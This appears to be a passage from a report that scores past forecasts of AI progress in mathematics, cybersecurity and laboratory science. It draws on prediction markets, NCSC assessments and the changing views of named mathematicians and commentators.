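Some questions left out AI altogether. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance that somebody would solve another Millennium Prize Problem before 2028 (Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*). A second group gave September 2031 as the median date for the next solution. That date appears beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), on which 230 forecasters in November 2025 put the chance at 38%. The first two forecasts are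 hard to reconcile, since the first implies a median date before 2028, almost four years earlier than the second.

### Forecasts with simpler conditions

Two forecasts come closer to measuring whether AI could find a proof. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave AI a 29% chance of solving one of the open conjectures listed on a Wikipedia page before 2027, and a 50% chance before 2029. Mathematicians have to accept the proof, but the market counts the day it appears online, regardless of when a journal publishes it or a committee awards a prize.

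If the traders accept the Unique Games proof, as seems likely, the answer for 2027 will be yes. The 29% forecast would then have a squared error of about 0.50, twice that of a 50% forecast. That would be a clear miss for a forecast made only six months ahead, when AI had already solved more than half of the First Proof questions. However, the market was small and used play money.

The other is the date for the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2025 the Metaculus median, from 21 forecasters, was December 2059. It had moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and to about 2035 just before the proof was announced that November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date, but he doubts they expected one anywhere near 2026. Claude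 did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

After the announcement, some people may have overcorrected. The market price for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50% in roughly a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when the problem would be settled had been September 2072.

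Forecasts that AI was unlikely to make a discovery have sometimes been right. In January 2025, a group of 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem before July of that year (Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*). No AI system solved one in that time.

### Errors in cyber, mathematics and science

The comparison between fields is lopsided, because people have asked for far more forecasts about mathematics than about anything else.

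| Field | Forecasts of test scores | Forecasts of new results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybench in 2025: 62% forecast, 82% actual | No scored forecast of AI-found vulnerabilities |
| Mathematics | MATH in 2022: 12.7% forecast, 50.3% actual; FrontierMath in 2025: 40% forecast, 40.7% actual | One of 129 conjectures before 2027: 29% chance, probably yes; Riemann hypothesis: about 2035, proved in 2026 |
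| Laboratory science | No comparable forecast | None due before 2030 |

In cybersecurity, there seem to be no public, scored forecasts of how many vulnerabilities AI would find, or of when it would find a new class of them. AISI raised its estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing, which is another sign that specialists had expected slower progress, but that estimate is also about performance on tests.

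Nobody can yet score some long-range forecasts about the laboratory sciences. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The top quarter of experts said 50% and the bottom quarter said 10%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The institute also asked about AI's spread through physics, materials science and medicine by 2030 (LEAP, 2025). Neither question would distinguish new discoveries from faster routine work very well, since a company can, for example, use AI to find a drug of a familiar kind.

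Test scores may be easier to forecast than first discoveries, since forecasters can extend the trend in past scores, while a famous problem usually has no partial score until somebody solves it. The AI Digest survey fits this idea because its forecasters were close on two of five benchmarks and their largest error was 20 points. The Riemann forecast, made only a week before the proof, was off by about nine years.

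But the older tests don't fit so well. AI reached the MATH score forecast for 2025 three years early, and the LiveCodeBench Pro score forecast for 2030 about five years early. The idea also looks weaker if one compares the probabilities that people gave to what happened. Superforecasters gave Olympiad gold 2.3%, while Manifold's traders gave the solution of a major conjecture 29%. (The superforecasters were looking three years ahead and the traders less than one, so this comparison is unfair to the superforecasters.)

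This section covers about a dozen test forecasts with known or nearly known results, plus those in Open Philanthropy's tournament. Only three forecasts of discovery have a reasonably clear result, and one of those was a correct prediction that nothing would happen in six months. The other two were wrong, and both results depend on the same few months of progress. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems falling to AI, or to people with heavy AI assistance, in those months. If one improvement in the models explains most of these solutions, the two misses are nearly a single data point. People are also more likely to look up old forecasts after a surprise, which makes forecasters look worse than they are.

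The changes in the Riemann forecast may have been more informative than the dates. Within a year, the median moved from 2059 to the 2040s and then to about 2035, always earlier. Forecasters who were using all the evidence would move a date unpredictably, sometimes later and sometimes earlier. Anyone who noticed the pattern in October could reasonably have guessed that the forecast was still too late, though not that the proof was only weeks away.

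## What specialists said AI would not soon do

Survey and market forecasts come with numbers but seldom with reasons. Specialists who make predictions in words tend to explain why something will be hard for AI but leave the date and the odds vague. That vagueness makes their predictions harder to score, but when one fails, the stated reasons help to show which assumption was wrong.

The fairest sample would come from somebody who publishes predictions regularly, whatever happens to them afterwards. Britain's NCSC comes close to this.

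### Britain's cyber agency

The NCSC words its forecasts using a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, on which "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, covered the next two years. The agency expected AI to help attackers most with deceptive messages, and hardly at all with moving through a network after breaking in. It thought vulnerability research would keep relying on human experts in the near term. It reasoned that attackers would need good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking to do anything sophisticated with AI, and that few besides the most capable states had all of these. The agency also assumed no transformative breakthrough in AI, and advised readers to keep that assumption under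 review.

In May 2025 the NCSC followed this with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The table gives the main forecasts from both assessments.

| Possible development | Date of forecast | Probability on the scale | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | January 2024 | 25–35% | No clear public case |
| AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | May 2025 | 80–90% | Correct so far |
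| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | 25–35% | Depends on whether a simulation counts |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag | May 2025 | 40–50% | Too vague to score |

The forecast about automated attacks is the hardest to settle. The NCSC added that skilled people would need to stay involved. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy network were automated from end to end, but nobody was defending the network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection or cause harm in a live network.

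A case outside the laboratory fits the NCSC's forecast better. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

If one counts the simulation, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as answering 50%. If only real attacks count and none comes to light, it gets 0.09, which is good. (The phrase "to 2027" adds to the difficulty, because it could mean the start or the end of that year.)

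The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the day AISI published them, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called them "a significant step up in cyber capability", though not proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thought the latest models could possibly, perhaps probably, compromise some British company networks, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks. The NCSC also warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date, which seems to include its own assessment of May 2025.

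The forecast about familiar methods has proved largely accurate. When the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, it said the tools gave the attackers no capability that a typical attacker didn't already have. Martin adds that these tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect. The forecast was partly about what attackers would choose to do, and most could still rely on old flaws.

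In 2024 the NCSC also said that if attackers were using AI effectively, attacks would become more numerous, more complex and more damaging. These are lagging indicators. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's range The Last Ones in April 2026, and the NCSC dated the rise in attacks from September, five months later. According to AISI reporting, open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, so this delay is roughly what we would expect if many attackers were waiting for cheap models to catch up. One such interval is weak evidence, but the NCSC now reasons similarly and expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy tests at some point in 2027.

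The NCSC's successor assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. Martin reports that the agency considers it highly likely that someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency also expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Both predictions could come true without AI discovering anything.

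### Daniel Litt on mathematics

On 21 July 2025, days after AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad, Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought the obstacles to autonomous research included long contexts, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but he allowed that some or all of these might be solved soon or already have been.

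The Riemann proof came 16 months later. Litt's claim was still correct as worded, because he said only that the Olympiad results did not mean such a proof was near. Metaculus forecasters did not expect one for decades either. Litt's list also concerned AI working alone, whereas Levent Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the proof. Still, anyone who took Litt's remark as a hint about timing would have been badly misled.

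Litt had made a more precise prediction in March 2025, when he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce on its own, at a cost comparable to human experts', papers as good as the best few of 2025. He gave odds of three to one, which suggests he put AI's chances at 25% or less. In February 2026, three months before AI refuted the unit distance conjecture, he wrote in the essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* that he now expected to lose.

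In an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026, shortly before that essay, Litt rated the open problems AI had solved as no harder than easy or medium Olympiad problems. He said the models were good at inequalities, where they could explore by writing code. He thought they were weak in number theory and in algebraic geometry, where they mostly looked for a similar statement in the literature and added a step or two. He said they had not really solved any problem that required creativity, and he doubted that they raised mathematicians' productivity by more than one or two percent.

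He did expect AI to settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and, ideally, spent a few hours on. AI had easily exceeded that by May. The weaknesses he described did not last long. The unit distance refutation used algebraic number theory, the Jacobian conjecture belongs partly to algebraic geometry, and the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in number theory.

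Litt thought the biggest obstacle to AI doing mathematics was the same as in other work, namely that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. Once they could complete software projects of that length, he would not be surprised to see them do high-quality mathematics.

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 3.1-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is more than 300 times as long, or over eight doublings of task length. That same month, a model from OpenAI refuted Erdős's conjecture. AI therefore produced important mathematics while it was still far from completing six-month software projects.

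Litt had already suggested how this could happen. His interviewer noticed a tension between two of his explanations, that models lacked good ideas and that they lacked time. Litt agreed, and said a new technique might arguably be a combination of a hundred different things, with time as at least one ingredient. A person needs months to try the combinations, but a company can run many copies of a model at once. Litt also told Epoch AI that the time people need to solve a problem is a poor measure of its difficulty, which is a good reason not to rely on his six-month threshold.

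### Two complexity theorists

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson reported a more modest success in *The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, 2025). GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof about quantum computing that he and Freek Witteveen were working on. They were studying a large matrix, or table of numbers, that changed with a parameter θ. They had to show that its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the matrix can stretch things, could not start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1.

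GPT-5's first suggestion was wrong, and Aaronson explained why. After a few more attempts, and within half an hour, it proposed looking at the sum

1/(1 − λ₁(θ)) + 1/(1 − λ₂(θ)) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N(θ))

where the λs are the eigenvalues. If any of them comes very close to 1, its term becomes enormous, so the sum reveals it. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials of limited degree, which restricts how wildly it can behave as θ changes.

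Readers soon pointed out that specialists in random matrices use much the same function. One reader, Phillip Harris, proposed a simpler function, which Aaronson thought would also solve one of the paper's open problems. Aaronson agreed that the step should have been obvious to him and Witteveen. But he thought filling in such steps was a very big deal, because it sped up the discovery itself and not just the writing. On this report's scale of novelty, GPT-5 applied a known tool to a new problem.

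Aaronson judged at the time that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper", at least if the paper had to be correct and good. He did not guess how long that would remain true. It remained true for about a year, until OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts in October 2026, although critics of their attribution might still dispute that they are good.

By 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in his field, Aaronson wrote on his blog that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, disagreed. In his December post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Fortnow also believes that P and NP are different but sees no good approach to proving it.

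Complexity theory supports Fortnow's reason. Theorists have proved that several broad families of techniques cannot settle P versus NP by themselves, so a proof would very probably need a new method. An AI proof of P ≠ NP would therefore be an unusually clear sign of discovery. The problem was still open on 3 December, but that supports Fortnow's prediction only slightly, because the prediction covers the rest of his life. Aaronson's "not far" is even harder to judge because it has no deadline.

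### Asking new questions

In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, published the essay *The Einstein AI Model*. He compared language models to excellent students, who answer whatever their teachers ask. He argued that the greatest scientists asked questions nobody else had thought of, or doubted what everyone around them believed. Developers train models to predict existing text and test them on questions with known answers, and Wolf expected this to produce obedient assistants rather than great scientists.

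Wolf has been right about questions so far, since people chose the famous mathematical problems that AI solved, and James Kettle chose which of his system's findings to pursue. But the Unique Games proof does not fit easily into Wolf's contrast between good students and original thinkers, because a model answered someone else's question and apparently had to invent a new method to do it.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of the kind of originality Wolf had in mind. The test is to train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis did not think the models available when he proposed it could pass.

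By early December 2026, no company had announced that a model had passed the test. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a modern model, and a model might fail because it was trained on too little text. A pass could also mislead. Einstein had to realise that gravity and acceleration were worth thinking about together, so a tester who asks about that connection gives away much of the answer. To measure what Wolf cares about, the tester would have to let the model choose the question.

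### Which reasons failed

The specialists' reasons fall into three groups: abilities that AI lacked, data or rewards that its developers lacked, and general caution.

| Reason for doubt | Who gave it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot plan or work for months | Litt | Important proofs came anyway, some with a person directing the work |
| AI cannot solve problems that need creativity | Litt | Probably overtaken by October 2026 |
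| AI does not ask original questions | Wolf | No clear counterexample |
| Nobody has a good approach | Fortnow | P versus NP is still open |
| There is too little good data | NCSC in 2024, Litt | Did not prevent major results |
| Rewards are unclear | Litt, and in effect Wolf | Fits the pattern of results so far |
| Surprises may happen | NCSC in 2025, Litt | Cannot fail |

The argument that attackers would lack training data failed most clearly. In 2024 the NCSC thought an attacker might need something like a state's private collection of malware to train an AI. Instead, AI companies trained general models, and attackers used those. The NCSC had also written that data and expertise might become less important as more sophisticated models spread.

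The argument from unclear rewards has held up much better. A proof checker can immediately verify whether a model's proof is valid, so a developer can have the model make thousands of attempts and train it on the ones that work, with no need for human-written proofs. Tools can also automatically confirm many memory errors in software. No comparable tool can check whether a question is worth asking or whether a drug will help patients, and those are the areas where AI has made no clear discovery.

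This explanation is partly a guess, because the companies have not published how they trained their best models. Laboratory experiments are also slow, and that alone could explain the lack of biological discoveries. AI research is a useful comparison because its experiments are fast and some of its results are easy to score. OpenAI's pretraining loss is one such score, and it improved sharply in 2026, as the explanation based on rewards would predict. However, the record doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement.

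Specialists had different reasons for saying that AI lacked certain abilities. Litt's doubts about planning and creativity came from watching how models handled problems he gave them. He described those models well, but it would be a mistake to assume that the next ones would fail in the same way. Wolf's doubt was about what developers reward, so a larger model with the same training would not necessarily resolve it. That may be why his doubt has lasted longer, though it has also been harder to disprove, because mathematicians can take years to recognise a fruitful question.

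General caution is honest but gives forecasters little to use. The NCSC was right when it wrote in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely", but nobody could have told from this what the surprise would be or when to prepare for it.

### Who changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to ask his guests why language models, which had memorised so much of human knowledge, had not combined any of it to make a discovery. In 2025, though, he expected a long wait mainly because models did not learn on the job as people do. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

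On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

Those results answer the question Patel used to ask his guests. They don't directly address his worry about learning on the job, since a model can prove a theorem without remembering last week's work. His forecast for AI research seems easier to defend than his forecast for every field, because AI researchers can often score their experiments automatically, as mathematicians can check proofs. Experts in many other fields have no comparable way to check their work.

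Ege Erdil, another co-founder of Mechanize, has changed his forecasts much less. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he had put the automation of all remote work at about 2045, so he too now expects automation sooner.

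Erdil's 2025 essay relied more on economic trends than on intellectual feats. He looked at how fast spending on AI was growing and how much of the economy's work AI could do, and he doubted that clever software could greatly accelerate research without more computing power for experiments. Economic measures are harder to inflate by picking a few impressive cases. But they lag, because companies take time to adopt even a very capable system, and they would have given no warning of the autumn's proofs.

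Another famous proof would do little to settle the disagreement between Patel and Erdil, because both could be right about mathematics and still disagree about everything else. The share of research work that still needs people, such as Google DeepMind's figure for code changes, would be more informative. If Patel is right that AI will match the best AI researchers by the end of 2028, that share should fall steeply before then. Erdil's forecast allows for a much slower decline.
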